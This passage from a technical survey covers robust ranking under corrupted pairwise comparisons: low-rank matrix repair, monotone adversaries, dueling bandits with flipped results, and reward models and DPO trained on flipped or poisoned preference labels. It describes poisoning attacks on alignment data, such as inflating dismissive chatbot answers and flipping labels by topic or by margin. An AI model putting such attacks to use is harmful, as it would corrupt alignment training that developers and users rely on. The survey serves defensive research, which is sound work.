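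According to the paper's abstract, the method tolerates a number of corrupted results per item that grows in proportion to n. The theorem for the Bradley–Terry model allows n/(1024μ²) corrupted entries in each row, where μ measures how much the low-rank matrix depends on a few of its rows. Under Nguyen and colleagues' formula for μ, μ² is at least n/2, so the theorem allows at most 1/512 of a corrupted entry per row, which means it permits no corruption.

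That formula overstates μ. From the definition, μ² is ½(1 + M/m), where M is the largest squared deviation of a score from the mean and m is the average squared deviation. So μ² is at least 1, and about 2 for evenly spaced scores. The allowance then grows with n, but an item's row must have at least 1,024 entries before the theorem allows one of them to be corrupt, or about 2,048 if the scores are evenly spaced. The experiments used 500 items or fewer. A second theorem, for data with missing pairs, covers only random errors much smaller than the smallest gap between two scores.

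The method did better in practice than the theorem guarantees, though mostly against random errors. With 15 chatbot answers to one prompt and no missing pairs, it fully repaired the matrix when 10 per cent of the comparisons were corrupt. With 15 artificial answers added, each weaker than every real one, it could tolerate 40 per cent corruption.

In a more deliberate attack, Nguyen and colleagues added five dismissive answers to each of 80 prompts and inflated those answers' results. They trained a language model on the rankings and had another model compare its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The trained model won 8.2 per cent of the comparisons when trained on the original rankings, none when trained on the corrupted ones and 10.8 per cent when trained on the repaired ones. The inflated results raised the matrices' rank well above 2, which revealed the attack.

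A complete single-cut attack would not raise the rank of the matrix, because it has the same effect as adding a constant to the scores on one side of the cut. The result is another matrix of the form θ′1ᵀ − 1θ′ᵀ, which also has rank 2, so the sparse part can be zero.

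## When an adversary adds honest comparisons

An adversary can distort the comparison graph without falsifying any results. Suppose each pair of n items enters the schedule independently with probability p. The adversary sees the resulting graph and adds any other pairs it chooses. Raters then judge every scheduled pair L times, with outcomes that follow the Bradley–Terry model. In *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether an analyst can still find the best K items. Researchers call such a graph semi-random because chance produced only part of it, and they call the adversary monotone because it can add comparisons but never remove them.

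The adversary can represent uneven sampling as well as a deliberate attack. In *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries*, Lee, Makur and Singh (2026) give the example of a researcher who samples pairs from one set of items and enlarges the set halfway through, so that pairs from the original set are overrepresented. Similarly, chess players may meet opponents from their own country more often than others. In such cases, each pair has its own sampling probability between p and 1. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) proves that this is a special case of the semi-random model. The proof draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every pair. Pairs whose number is below p form a uniform random graph, and those whose number is between p and their own sampling probability are the adversary's additions.

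### How extra comparisons can do harm

Proofs for uniform sampling assume that the pairs are independent and that all items have similar numbers of opponents, and the adversary can violate both assumptions. Older results for arbitrary graphs don't need these assumptions, but they can require far more comparisons. Yang and colleagues note that when the sample is uniform, one such result requires 1/p times as many comparisons as necessary. With 10,000 items and about ten opponents each, 1/p is about 1,000.

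Newer bounds use the graph's algebraic connectivity λ, which is the smallest possible value of

Σ aᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ)², summed over compared pairs,

where the numbers vᵢ sum to zero and their squares sum to 1. Here aᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between i and j, which is 1 unless the analyst changes it. If few edges link two large groups, λ is small, because v can take one value in each group. Adding an edge never lowers λ, since it adds a term that cannot be negative. But it can raise d_max, the largest number of opponents of any item, while λ stays the same.

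Take eight equally strong items in two groups of four, and suppose raters have compared each item with all four in the other group. Both λ and d_max are then 4. If the adversary adds all six pairs within the first group, λ is still 4 but d_max rises to 7. The error bound that Yang and colleagues prove for maximum likelihood holds only if L is at least of the order

b⁴ d_max⁴ log³n / λ⁵,

where b is the ratio of the largest item weight to the smallest. The six extra pairs therefore multiply the required number of comparisons per pair by (7/4)⁴, or 9.4.

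The guarantee for Rank Centrality, the random-walk method, also gets weaker, because a higher d_max slows the walk. The walk's spectral gap, which measures how quickly it settles, falls from 0.5 to 0.29, and the error bound grows as the spectral gap shrinks. But the estimates themselves don't get worse in this example. To a first approximation, the variance of the estimated difference between two items' scores halves within the first group and stays the same within the second.

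When items differ in strength, adding honest comparisons can make Rank Centrality less accurate. Suppose A and B are equally strong, and C beats either of them nine times in ten. Raters have compared A with B and A with C, 100 times each, and the adversary adds 100 honest comparisons between B and C. The standard error of Rank Centrality's estimate of the gap between A and B rises from 0.20 to about 0.25. Its random walk spends nine-elevenths of its time at C, so the estimate now depends heavily on how C's few losses divide between A and B. If A beats C 13 times and B beats C 10 times, Rank Centrality puts A ahead of B by 0.14, even if A and B split their own 100 comparisons evenly. Maximum likelihood gives C's losses less weight and puts A ahead by 0.05. The added comparisons lower its standard error from 0.20 to 0.18.

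### Reweighting the edges

Yang and colleagues give each edge a weight, chosen so that the weighted graph resembles a uniform sample. They then maximize the weighted log-likelihood

Σ aᵢⱼ(cᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ + cⱼᵢ ln pⱼᵢ)

and pick the K items with the highest scores. In a uniform random graph that is dense enough to be safely connected, λ is almost certainly at least np/2, and no item has more than 2np opponents. The weights have to restore these two properties. The method therefore maximizes λ under two limits: each edge weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights of any one item's edges add up to at most 2np.

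The analyst doesn't have to know which edges the adversary added. Giving the added edges weight 0 and the original edges weight 1 would satisfy both limits and make λ at least np/2, so the best weights must do at least as well. In the eight-item graph with a limit of 4 per item, the only best choice gives the six added pairs weight 0, which recovers the original graph. But the limit depends on p, so the analyst must know or estimate the base sampling rate.

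Finding the weights is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimization over matrices. The algorithm solves it approximately, in rounds:

1. It places the items as points in space, putting items close together if the weights chosen so far connect them well.
2. It calculates the squared length of every edge. Long edges join parts of the graph that still lack connections.
3. It goes through the edges from longest to shortest and gives each one weight 1 if both its items are still within their limits.

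After 8 log n/ε² rounds, where ε sets the precision, the algorithm averages the weights from all rounds. The resulting λ is at least nearly half the maximum, and the running time is nearly proportional to the size of the graph. The algorithm computes the weights without using the comparison results. The proof relies on this, because weights that depended on the results could bias the scores.

Let Δ = θ_K − θ_{K+1} be the score gap between the last item in the top K and the first one outside it. If npL is at least of the order b⁴ log³n, the weighted estimate of every score is, with high probability, within an order of b√(log n/(npL)) of the truth. An item outside the top K cannot overtake one inside it if every error is below Δ/2, so the method finds exactly the right K items when

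n²pL ≥ C b² n log n / Δ²

for some constant C. The left side is about twice the number of comparisons in the random part of the data, and the adversary's additions don't count towards it. For bounded b, no method can succeed with a smaller order of comparisons, even without an adversary. The result falls short of this optimum only when Δ is larger than about 1/log n. The condition on npL then asks for up to log²n times the minimum.

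In their simulation, Yang and colleagues gave ten of 200 items a score Δ above the rest, with Δ between 0.02 and 0.62. They set p to 0.25 and L to 10, and ran 50 trials for each Δ. The adversary picked about 67 items from each half of the list and added every missing pair within each group. The researchers compared the weighted estimate on this enlarged graph with ordinary maximum likelihood on the original one. They did not try ordinary maximum likelihood on the enlarged graph, so the test cannot show whether the weights were needed. The attack was also mild, raising the number of opponents per affected item from about 50 to about 99, just under the theorem's limit of 2np = 100.

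### Maximum likelihood without weights

Yang and colleagues left open whether ordinary maximum likelihood would do just as well. They proved that it does in the case where items form clusters and pairs within a cluster are more likely to be sampled, under slightly stricter conditions on the sample size.

A more general answer follows from the error bound of Han and colleagues, which holds for any sufficiently well-connected graph if b is bounded. Besides the part that depends on the effective resistance between two items, the bound has a part of order log²n/λ, with λ now counting every comparison. Neither part contains d_max. Since extra comparisons cannot raise the resistance or lower λ, the largest error under any monotone adversary is at most of the order

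√(log n/(npL)) + log²n/(npL).

Once npL is at least of order log³n, the second term is at most a constant times the first. Maximum likelihood then achieves the same error rate as the weighted estimate, under the same condition, without using the weights.

Uneven sampling can still make confidence intervals unreliable. In a simulation with 8,192 items, Han and colleagues raised the sampling probability of every pair that involved one of 20 chosen items from 0.008 to 0.8. The average error in the estimated gaps among those 20 items fell from 0.34 to 0.039, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals for those gaps contained the true value much less than 95 per cent of the time. Intervals for other pairs remained accurate.

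The cause is a small bias, which can shrink more slowly than the random error as an item gains opponents. Han and colleagues calculate this bias for two items with scores of ln 2 and −ln 2 that are never compared with each other but are each compared L times with each of the same n − 2 average items. The estimated gap between their scores is too large by about 3/(4L), and its standard error is about 3/√((n − 2)L). With 2,048 items and L = 50, the bias is 1.6 standard errors, and a 95 per cent interval would contain the true gap about 64 per cent of the time.

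Real schedules may cause fewer problems. Han and colleagues simulated results for the real schedule of 124,005 men's tennis matches among 1,076 players, who had played 21 to 1,503 matches each. For nine pairs of players, the intervals contained the true gap in 93.6 to 96.4 per cent of trials, even though four of those pairs had never met.

### Spectral ranking under the same adversary

Lee and colleagues extended the analysis to Rank Centrality. Their adversary is a little weaker, since it sets each pair's sampling probability between p and 1 without first seeing the random graph. They bound the largest error in any item's weight, relative to the largest weight. Without reweighting, this error is on the order of √(log n/(npL)), as under uniform sampling, if the walk's spectral gap stays above a fixed constant and no item's sampling probabilities are too uneven. A fixed number of equal clusters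 meets these conditions if the graph is dense enough and pairs within a cluster are at most a constant factor more likely to meet than pairs across clusters. However, the theorem requires np to be at least 10,240 log n, so it does not apply to fewer than roughly 120,000 items, even if raters compare every pair.

For graphs with a smaller gap, Lee and colleagues multiply the walk's chance of moving between i and j by the edge weight aᵢⱼ from Yang and colleagues' algorithm. The change is the same in both directions, so the true item weights still balance the walk. The error is then at most of the order

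√(log n/(npL)) + √(n log n/((np)³L)).

The second term is √n/(np) times the first. The bound therefore matches uniform sampling only if each item has at least about √n opponents from the random part of the graph. For 10,000 items, that means about 100 opponents each, whereas the weighted-likelihood theorem requires only on the order of log n, or about 9. Lee and colleagues suggest that a different proof might remove this difference.

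Their first experiment used n items, from 30 to 135, in three equal blocks. Raters compared all pairs within block 1 and all pairs between blocks 1 and 2, but none between blocks 1 and 3. They compared each remaining pair with probability 2 ln n/n. With 135 items, each item in block 1 has 89 opponents, while those in block 3 have only six or seven on average. As n grew, the spectral gap of the unweighted walk fell towards zero. Reweighting kept the gap roughly constant and reduced the median error over 25 runs, especially at high n. The theorems don't cover this experiment because pairs between blocks 1 and 3 had no chance of being compared.

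The second experiment used uniform random graphs. Reweighting again widened the spectral gap but did not reduce the error, so a wider gap does not by itself mean a better ranking.

### What reweighting cannot repair

Edge weights depend only on the schedule, so a false vote counts as much as a true one on the same pair. Reweighting can make false votes more powerful. In the eight-item graph, if each edge has conductance 1, giving the six added pairs no weight raises the effective resistance between items in opposite groups from 0.34 to 0.44. A flipped vote between two such items then moves their gap by 27 per cent more, because the honest comparisons that limited its effect no longer count.

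Weights also cannot correct for prompts that favour one item. Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B on 60 per cent of programming questions and 40 per cent of other questions. A hundred votes, split evenly between the two kinds, give a tie. If an adversary adds 100 honest votes on programming questions, A leads by 110 to 90, a score gap of 0.20. All 200 votes belong to the same edge, so any weight multiplies both chatbots' wins equally and leaves the gap unchanged. Recruiting raters who prefer A's style has the same effect. The semi-random model excludes both tactics by assuming that each pair has one win probability, regardless of prompt or rater. Detecting them requires information that the comparison graph does not contain, such as each prompt's topic or each rater's identity.

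An adversary can also bias the record if it sees results before deciding which ones to submit. If two equal items have each won 50 of their 100 contests, the adversary can hold 20 more and report only the ten that its favourite won, which changes the record to 60–50. Every reported vote is genuine, but no edge weight can restore the tie.

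## Dueling bandits with corrupted feedback

Most of the methods so far analyse a finished set of comparisons. A website that tests recommendations on its visitors instead collects comparisons one at a time and uses earlier results to choose the next pair. A false result can then both distort the estimates and steer later comparisons away from the pairs that would expose the error. Computer scientists study this setting as the dueling bandit problem, a variant of the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts.

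A learner has K items and T rounds. In each round it picks two items, observes which one wins and incurs regret for not choosing the best item, usually defined as the Condorcet winner, which beats every other item with probability above ½. If the best item beats item i with probability ½ + Δᵢ, then Δᵢ is item i's gap. A round's regret is the average gap of the two items picked, and total regret is the sum over all rounds. (Some papers add the two gaps instead, which doubles the regret.) Playing the best item against itself adds no regret but gives no information, so the learner has to try worse items just often enough to identify the best one. Without corruption, the lowest achievable regret is of order Σ log T/Δᵢ, summed over the other items.

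The corruption budget C is the total distortion that an adversary introduces over the T rounds. If the adversary can only flip labels, C is the number of flips. Unlike a corruption fraction, C is not divided by T, so 1,000 flips give C = 1,000 whether T is ten thousand or a million.

### How a few early flips eliminate the best item

Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, describe a simple elimination algorithm. It compares the remaining items in turn and permanently drops any item that is clearly losing to another. If i and j have met n times by round t, it drops i when

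p̂ + √(ln(Kt/δ)/n) < ½,

where p̂ is the share of those meetings that i won and δ is the accepted probability of a mistake.

Suppose the algorithm compares two items, A and B, in every round until it drops one. A wins 60 per cent of the time, and δ = 0.05. With uncorrupted results, the algorithm needs roughly 1,000 rounds to drop B, with a total regret of about 50. But if A's first 29 recorded results are all losses, the algorithm drops A. A would have won about 17 of those 29 comparisons, so the adversary needs to flip only about 17 results. From then on, the algorithm plays B against itself and incurs a regret of 0.1 per round, or about 100,000 over a million rounds. Setting δ to one in a million raises the number of flips needed only to about 46.

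An analyst might notice 29 straight losses, but *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021) describes an attack that leaves no such trace. The adversary flips each of the better item's wins with probability 4Δ/(1 + 2Δ). For Δ = 0.1, this probability is 1/3, which lowers A's win probability from 0.6 to 0.4. The results then have the same distribution as honest results would if B were better by the same margin. In the example, this attack eliminates A after about 1,070 rounds and 210 flips.

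Agarwal and colleagues show that an adversary can force regret proportional to T on four standard algorithms by flipping on the order of log T/Δ comparison results. Two of the four never permanently eliminate an item, but they choose pairs predictably and seldom return to an item that looks worse. The adversary therefore needs to flip results only when the best item is compared with its rival.

The same attack gives a lower bound on regret for every algorithm. It flips 2Δ results per round on average, so a budget of C lasts for about C/(2Δ) rounds. During those rounds, the learner cannot tell whether A is better and the results are corrupted, or B is better and they are uncorrupted. Whichever pair it picks, its regrets in the two cases add up to Δ per round, or C/2 in total, so its regret is at least C/4 in at least one case.

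### Keeping every item in play

The algorithm that Agarwal and colleagues propose, Winner Isolation With Recourse, takes two safeguards from earlier work on ordinary bandits. It never drops an item for good, and it picks one of the two items at random. The other is the anchor, its current candidate for the best item. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws a challenger, with probability proportional to 1 over the square of the challenger's estimated gap, and plays it against the anchor.
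2. If the challenger has now won most of its meetings with the anchor, it becomes the new anchor.
3. At the end of each epoch (a block of rounds), it estimates every gap again from that epoch's results alone. The minimum length of an epoch quadruples each time.

This lets the best item recover. In the example, 29 straight losses leave A 29 wins behind B, but A gains back an average of 0.2 wins per uncorrupted meeting, so it regains the lead after about 145 more meetings. The gap estimates recover too, because each epoch discards the earlier data and later epochs are so long that a fixed number of flips hardly affects them. The random draw helps because this adversary has to flip results before it knows which challenger the learner will pick. Flips on pairs the learner does not play still count towards C.

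With high probability, and apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of the order

K²C/Δ_min + Σ K²/Δᵢ² + Σ log T/Δᵢ,

where Δ_min is the smallest gap. The learner doesn't need to know C or any limit on it. Only flips in the Condorcet winner's own comparisons count, so an adversary gains nothing by falsifying results between two inferior items. As T grows without corruption, the last term dominates and the regret approaches the best possible order. But each flip may be expensive. With ten items and a smallest gap of 0.1, the factor K²/Δ_min is 1,000, whereas the lower bound charges only a constant per flip.

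### Two ordinary bandits playing each other

Saha and Gaillard removed that factor by reducing the problem to ordinary bandits, in which a learner picks one item per round and observes a loss. They run two copies of a bandit algorithm, and each copy picks one of the two items to be compared. A copy receives a loss of 1 if its item is beaten and 0 if it wins.

The two losses add up to 1. If each copy had played the best item against the other's choice, their expected losses would have added up to 1 minus the sum of the gaps of the two items chosen. The dueling regret is therefore half the sum of the two copies' regrets, so any guarantee for the bandit algorithm carries over.

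The bandit algorithm has to tolerate losses that change over time, because each copy's opponent is also learning. Saha and Gaillard use one by Zimmert and Seldin that does well both when losses follow a fixed distribution and when an adversary sets them. With it, expected regret is at most

Σ (4 log T + 12)/Δᵢ + 4 log T + 1/Δ_min + 1.5√K + 8 + 2C.

The learner again doesn't need to know C. The last term matches the lower bound up to a constant, and the regret per round goes to zero whenever C grows more slowly than T. For ten items, gaps of 0.1 and a million rounds, the bound is about 6,130 + 2C. A thousand flips raise it to about 8,130, while a learner that always picked inferior items would have a regret of 100,000. This bound applies to the average regret over many runs, whereas the one for Winner Isolation With Recourse holds with high probability in a single run.

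In simulations with ten items, Saha and Gaillard flipped 20 or 40 per cent of results at random and averaged 20 runs. Their algorithm, Versatile-DB, had lower regret than four others, but they did not compare it with Winner Isolation With Recourse. The simulations are also a weak test of adversarial corruption, because random flips at these rates only shrink every gap, to 0.6 or 0.2 times its size, and leave the best item in place. The number of flips grows in proportion to T, so the 2C term is too large for the bound to be useful.

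### Uncertainty weighting

Both algorithms treat items as unrelated, so their regret grows with K. A recommender with millions of items needs to use what it learns about one item to judge others. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) describes each item in its current context by d numerical features. An item's score is a weighted sum of its features, and the gap between two items' scores determines the probability that one beats the other, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The learner has to estimate only the d feature weights, however many items there are.

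Their adversary is also stronger because it sees which pair the learner picked and which item won before deciding whether to flip the result. This fits a fraudulent user, who knows what the website is showing. The learner can therefore no longer make the adversary waste flips by picking pairs at random.

The defence, uncertainty weighting, gives less weight to comparisons about which earlier data provide little information. Let x be the difference between the two items' features. Each comparison gets the weight

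ω = min{1, α/√(xᵀV⁻¹x)}, where V = λI + κ Σ ωxxᵀ, summed over earlier comparisons.

Here κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score gaps into probabilities, λ is a small constant that keeps V invertible, and α sets how strict the weighting is. V is a conservative version of the curvature matrix H, so xᵀV⁻¹x serves as the effective resistance and is large where there is little data. Huber's loss limits a vote's influence based on how surprising its result is, but these weights depend only on which pairs the learner has chosen.

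With these weights, one flip can move the estimated feature weights by at most α on the scale that V defines, so C flips can move them by at most αC. Setting α to √d/C, apart from a factor that depends on κ, limits the total shift to √d, which is about the size of the ordinary sampling error.

The drawback is that uncorrupted comparisons also lose weight. With five features, C = 25 and, for simplicity, κ = λ = 1, α is 0.09, and the first comparison between items that differ by one unit in an untested feature gets a weight of 0.09. If the learner keeps repeating it, the weight reaches 1 only after about 230 comparisons.

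The regret is at most of order (d√T + dC)/κ, up to logarithmic factors. Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound for every probability curve. For the Bradley–Terry curve, 1/κ grows quickly with the maximum score gap, from about 57 at a gap of 4 to nearly 3,000 at a gap of 8. A second version of the algorithm estimates the slope separately for each comparison, which removes κ from the √T term. κ remains in the C term because the adversary can concentrate its flips on lopsided pairs, where the slope is smallest.

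This algorithm needs to know C or an upper bound on it, C̄. If C is at most C̄, the regret is of order d√T + dC̄. If C exceeds C̄, there is no useful guarantee. Setting C̄ to √T does not increase the order of the regret, but over a million rounds it allows only about 1,000 flips, or 0.1 per cent of results. Di and colleagues cite a proof by He and others that, against an adversary this strong, an algorithm that is nearly optimal on uncorrupted data cannot also guarantee sublinear regret once C is sufficiently far above √T.

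*Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) extended the method to results that arrive late, such as those of a meal delivery service that may wait hours for a customer's verdict. Oh computes the weights from every pair the learner has chosen, including those still awaiting results, so the adversary cannot change the weights by delaying results. This also makes the effects of delay and corruption on regret add instead of multiply. The regret is of order d(√T + C + D), where D is the average delay if delays are random, or the square root of the total delay if an adversary sets them. The lower bound matches when delays are random, but its delay term is smaller by a factor of √d when they are adversarial.

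Oh's simulations used ten items, 25 flips, and either random delays averaging 100 rounds or adversarial delays totalling 10,000 rounds. Over ten runs, the new algorithm had lower average regret than Di and colleagues' algorithm, which was not designed for delays. Because there were so few flips, the simulations mainly test how the two algorithms handle delay.

### Corruption that fades over time

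People who are new to a service may misjudge what they like and improve with experience. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, ask whether a learner can exploit this improvement. In their model, corruption in round t shifts the gap in utility (the user's true liking for an item) by at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), for some ρ between 0 and 1. The total over T rounds is then at most of order T^ρ, which replaces C. Such a shift is much weaker than a flip. For example, with ρ = 0.75 and a constant of 1, the largest shift in round 10,000 is 0.1, which under the Bradley–Terry model turns even odds into a win probability of 52.5 per cent.

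The items are points in a d-dimensional space, such as all possible settings of a device, and utility decreases smoothly away from a single best point. Cheng and colleagues prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order d·max(√T, T^ρ) on some problem of this kind, even if it knows ρ. This bound has the same form as the one for arbitrary flips with C = T^ρ, so the learner gains no clear advantage from the corruption fading over time. One reason is that the corruption fades slowly. At ρ = 0.75, half of the total allowance comes after the first 40 per cent of rounds.

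Their algorithm, RoSMID, matches this bound apart from logarithmic factors. In each round it compares its current point with a random point nearby, uses the winner to estimate which direction is uphill, and takes a step. Its steps are smaller when more corruption is expected, which limits how far false results can move the point.

If ρ is unknown and the corruption need not fade, the analyst cannot tune the step size to ρ. Steps proportional to T^(−a), with a between ½ and 1, keep regret sublinear for total corruption below order T^((1+a)/2). On some problems, however, they lead to regret of at least order T^a even when no answers are corrupted. Raising a from ½ to 0.8 increases the corruption the learner can tolerate from about T^0.75 to about T^0.9, but its regret without corruption may then be of order T^0.8 or more.

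Cheng and colleagues tested RoSMID in five dimensions over 100,000 rounds, with five runs per setting. With ρ known, its regret grew more slowly than T^ρ for every ρ they tried from 0.5 to just below 1, judging by the last 1 per cent of each run. With ρ unknown, it performed best of four algorithms at ρ = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75. Sparring, an older method that runs two ordinary bandit algorithms against each other, did about as well but has no guarantee.

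### Preferences with no fixed winner

A corruption budget makes sense only if there are true preferences to corrupt. In the fully adversarial version, an adversary sets new win probabilities in every round, with no limit on how much they change. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) shows that the outcome depends on how the best item is defined.

If the same item remains the Condorcet winner in every round and only the margins change, the lowest achievable regret is of order √(KT), and Versatile-DB achieves it. But a Condorcet winner may not exist, even when preferences are fixed. Akash and colleagues point out that the web-search data set MSLR-WEB10k has none. The usual substitute is the Borda winner, the item with the highest probability of beating a randomly chosen opponent. A Borda winner always exists, although there may be ties. Under the Bradley–Terry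 model, it is the same item as the Condorcet winner.

Against an adversary, regret relative to the Borda winner is at least of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3). For K = 10 items and T = 1,000,000 rounds, this is about 21,500, compared with about 3,200 for √(KT), ignoring constants. The bound is higher because an item's Borda score depends on its results against every opponent. Matches between the two leading items do not show which of them does better against the rest, so the learner has to include poor items in some matches to measure the leaders' scores.

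A rough calculation gives the same rate. If the learner spends m rounds on random pairs, it incurs regret of order m and estimates each Borda score with an error of about √(K/m). Choosing an item that is worse by this much for the remaining rounds adds regret of up to T√(K/m). The two amounts are equal when m = K^(1/3)T^(2/3).

Akash and colleagues give an algorithm for this target that does not need to know whether preferences are fixed. It first assumes they are and gradually eliminates items with low Borda scores. If later results differ from earlier ones by more than chance can explain, it switches permanently to a strategy designed for adversaries. With fixed preferences, its regret grows only as a power of log T. Against an adversary, its regret is of order K√T + K^(1/3)T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound once T exceeds about K⁴. This threshold is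 10,000 rounds for ten items and a trillion rounds for 1,000 items.

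## Reward models trained on flipped labels, and losses that resist them

A reward model is usually a Bradley–Terry model in which a neural network computes the scores. The network takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, so it can score responses that no rater has compared. Training raises the probability σ(u) of each recorded choice, where u is the recorded winner's score minus the recorded loser's. Most pairs of responses get only one label, so there is seldom a second label to reveal a flip.

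Flipped labels can go unnoticed for months. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples, yet people found it only by inspecting the data by hand. Asking raters to explain their choices may not help much. Wu had 50 paid annotators choose between chatbot responses, then sometimes showed them the response they had rejected as if they had picked it. In 91 per cent of 200 such trials, they justified it as their choice without noticing the switch.

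### Swapping labels in HH-RLHF

Wu measured the damage from swapped labels using HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons between more and less helpful or harmless chatbot responses. Wu randomly swapped 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of the labels in its 160,800 training pairs, then trained reward models using two networks, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about two billion). Wu tested the models on a further 8,552 pairs with unchanged labels.

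The average reward margin, the mean of u over the test pairs, fell steadily. According to a curve fitted to the results, it halved at 16.3 per cent swapped labels for DeBERTa and at 32.6 per cent for Gemma. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss the corruption. For DeBERTa, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20 per cent and 4.5 with 30 per cent.

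The Bradley–Terry model explains this difference. Random flips shrink every margin but keep its sign, and accuracy depends only on the sign. If a model fitted the recorded odds exactly, the margin between two nearly equal responses would halve at 25 per cent flips, and the margin in a pair where one response is preferred 90 per cent of the time would halve at about 19 per cent. No margin would need more than 25 per cent flips to halve, so Gemma's figure is higher than this theory allows. Wu suggests that larger networks tolerate more corruption. Alternatively, one pass through the data may have been too little for Gemma to fit the odds closely.

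DeBERTa's scores followed response length more closely as more labels were swapped. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 per cent swapped. At 50 per cent the labels are random, yet longer responses still tended to rank higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. The network could not have learned this preference from random labels, so it presumably came from earlier training.

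Wu also used the corrupted models to select responses. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 candidates, a reward model selected the one it scored highest, and the model trained on unswapped labels judged the selection. Selecting the best of 64 raised the judge's score by 0.335 when the selecting model was clean, but did not raise it when half of the selecting model's training labels were swapped. Every corrupted model still gave its own selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so its scores falsely indicated an improvement. The judge was trained on the original HH-RLHF labels, which also contain errors.

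### Flips concentrated on particular pairs

Random swaps are a mild form of corruption. Swapping a random 30 per cent of training pairs reversed DeBERTa's predicted winner in 20 per cent of test pairs. When Wu instead swapped the 30 per cent with the smallest margins, the share rose to 40 per cent, close to the 44 per cent produced by labels assigned by coin toss. Swapping the pairs with the largest margins reversed only 23 per cent.

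This conflicts with a simple model in which scores are weighted sums of features. In that model, a flip does more harm when the two responses differ more in the features that matter, and such pairs tend to have large margins. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, did find severe damage from flipping clear pairs. They trained simulated robots on comparisons of recorded movements. In one task, flipping the clearest 6 per cent of comparisons left performance at 94 per cent of what training on the true reward achieved, but flipping the clearest 25 per cent cut it to 9 per cent. It is unclear why their result differs from Wu's. At least in Wu's experiment, the flip rate alone did not predict the damage well.

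An attacker can also choose which comparisons to flip based on their content. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the model trained on inflated results for dismissive answers never won. If an attacker flips every comparison on one topic, the rest of the data may not contradict the false labels, in which case none of the losses below can correct them.

### The noise-corrected loss

Researchers developed several of these losses for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by a multiple of ln(π/π₀), where π is the probability the language model now assigns to the response and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry loss, ℓ(u) = −ln σ(u), so the same corrections work for reward models.

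Let p = σ(u) be the fitted probability of the recorded outcome. The gradient of the log loss with respect to the score gap has magnitude 1 − p, which is the residual in the influence formula and never exceeds 1. A robust loss changes this gradient.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label flips independently with probability ε, below one half. They replace ℓ(u) with

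L(u) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(u) − εℓ(−u)] / (1 − 2ε).

To see that this removes the bias, let u be the score gap in favour of the response that the rater really preferred. The record is correct with probability 1 − ε, which gives a loss of L(u), and flipped with probability ε, which gives L(−u). The expected loss is therefore

(1 − ε)L(u) + εL(−u) = [(1 − ε)²ℓ(u) − ε(1 − ε)ℓ(−u) + ε(1 − ε)ℓ(−u) − ε²ℓ(u)] / (1 − 2ε).

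The two middle terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, so the expected loss is ℓ(u). On average, training on flipped labels with L is the same as training on the true labels with ℓ.

This holds only on average. The pull is now 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε), which is larger than before for every comparison. Flipped labels therefore pull harder in the wrong direction, and the method relies on the more numerous true labels to outweigh them. The pull is still bounded, now by (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε). Chowdhury and colleagues show that the method needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO does with clean labels, the same factor that Suh and colleagues found for top-K ranking.

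The analyst has to know ε. If the true flip rate is ε₀ and the true win probability is p₀, the loss fits a probability p that satisfies

p − ½ = (p₀ − ½)(1 − 2ε₀) / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.197, and 10 per cent of labels are flipped, so that A wins 82 of 100 recorded comparisons. Assuming a flip rate ε of 0.05 gives an estimated gap of 1.78, and assuming 0.15 gives 3.11. At 0.18 or more the estimate is infinite, because the assumed flips account for all of B's wins. If no labels were flipped and A wins 90 of 100, assuming a rate of 0.10 is enough to make the estimate infinite. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends values from 0.05 to 0.2 for real annotation data, a range that allows all of these outcomes.

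Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation, but the held-out labels contain flips too. With plenty of data, the ordinary loss on those labels is lowest at ε = 0, because the uncorrected model predicts noisy labels best.

Pairs with only one label also cause a problem. The ordinary loss levels off at zero as u grows, but L falls without limit, so nothing in L stops training from widening the gap. The theory avoids this by limiting the size of the parameters.

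### Label smoothing

Label smoothing adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it:

(1 − ε)ℓ(u) + εℓ(−u).

Eric Mitchell applied this to DPO in 2023 as conservative DPO (cDPO). The pull is 1 − p − ε, which turns negative once the fitted probability p exceeds 1 − ε. For a pair with a single label, the gap therefore stops growing at ln((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.197 for ε = 0.1. This prevents the overconfidence that the noise-corrected loss encourages.

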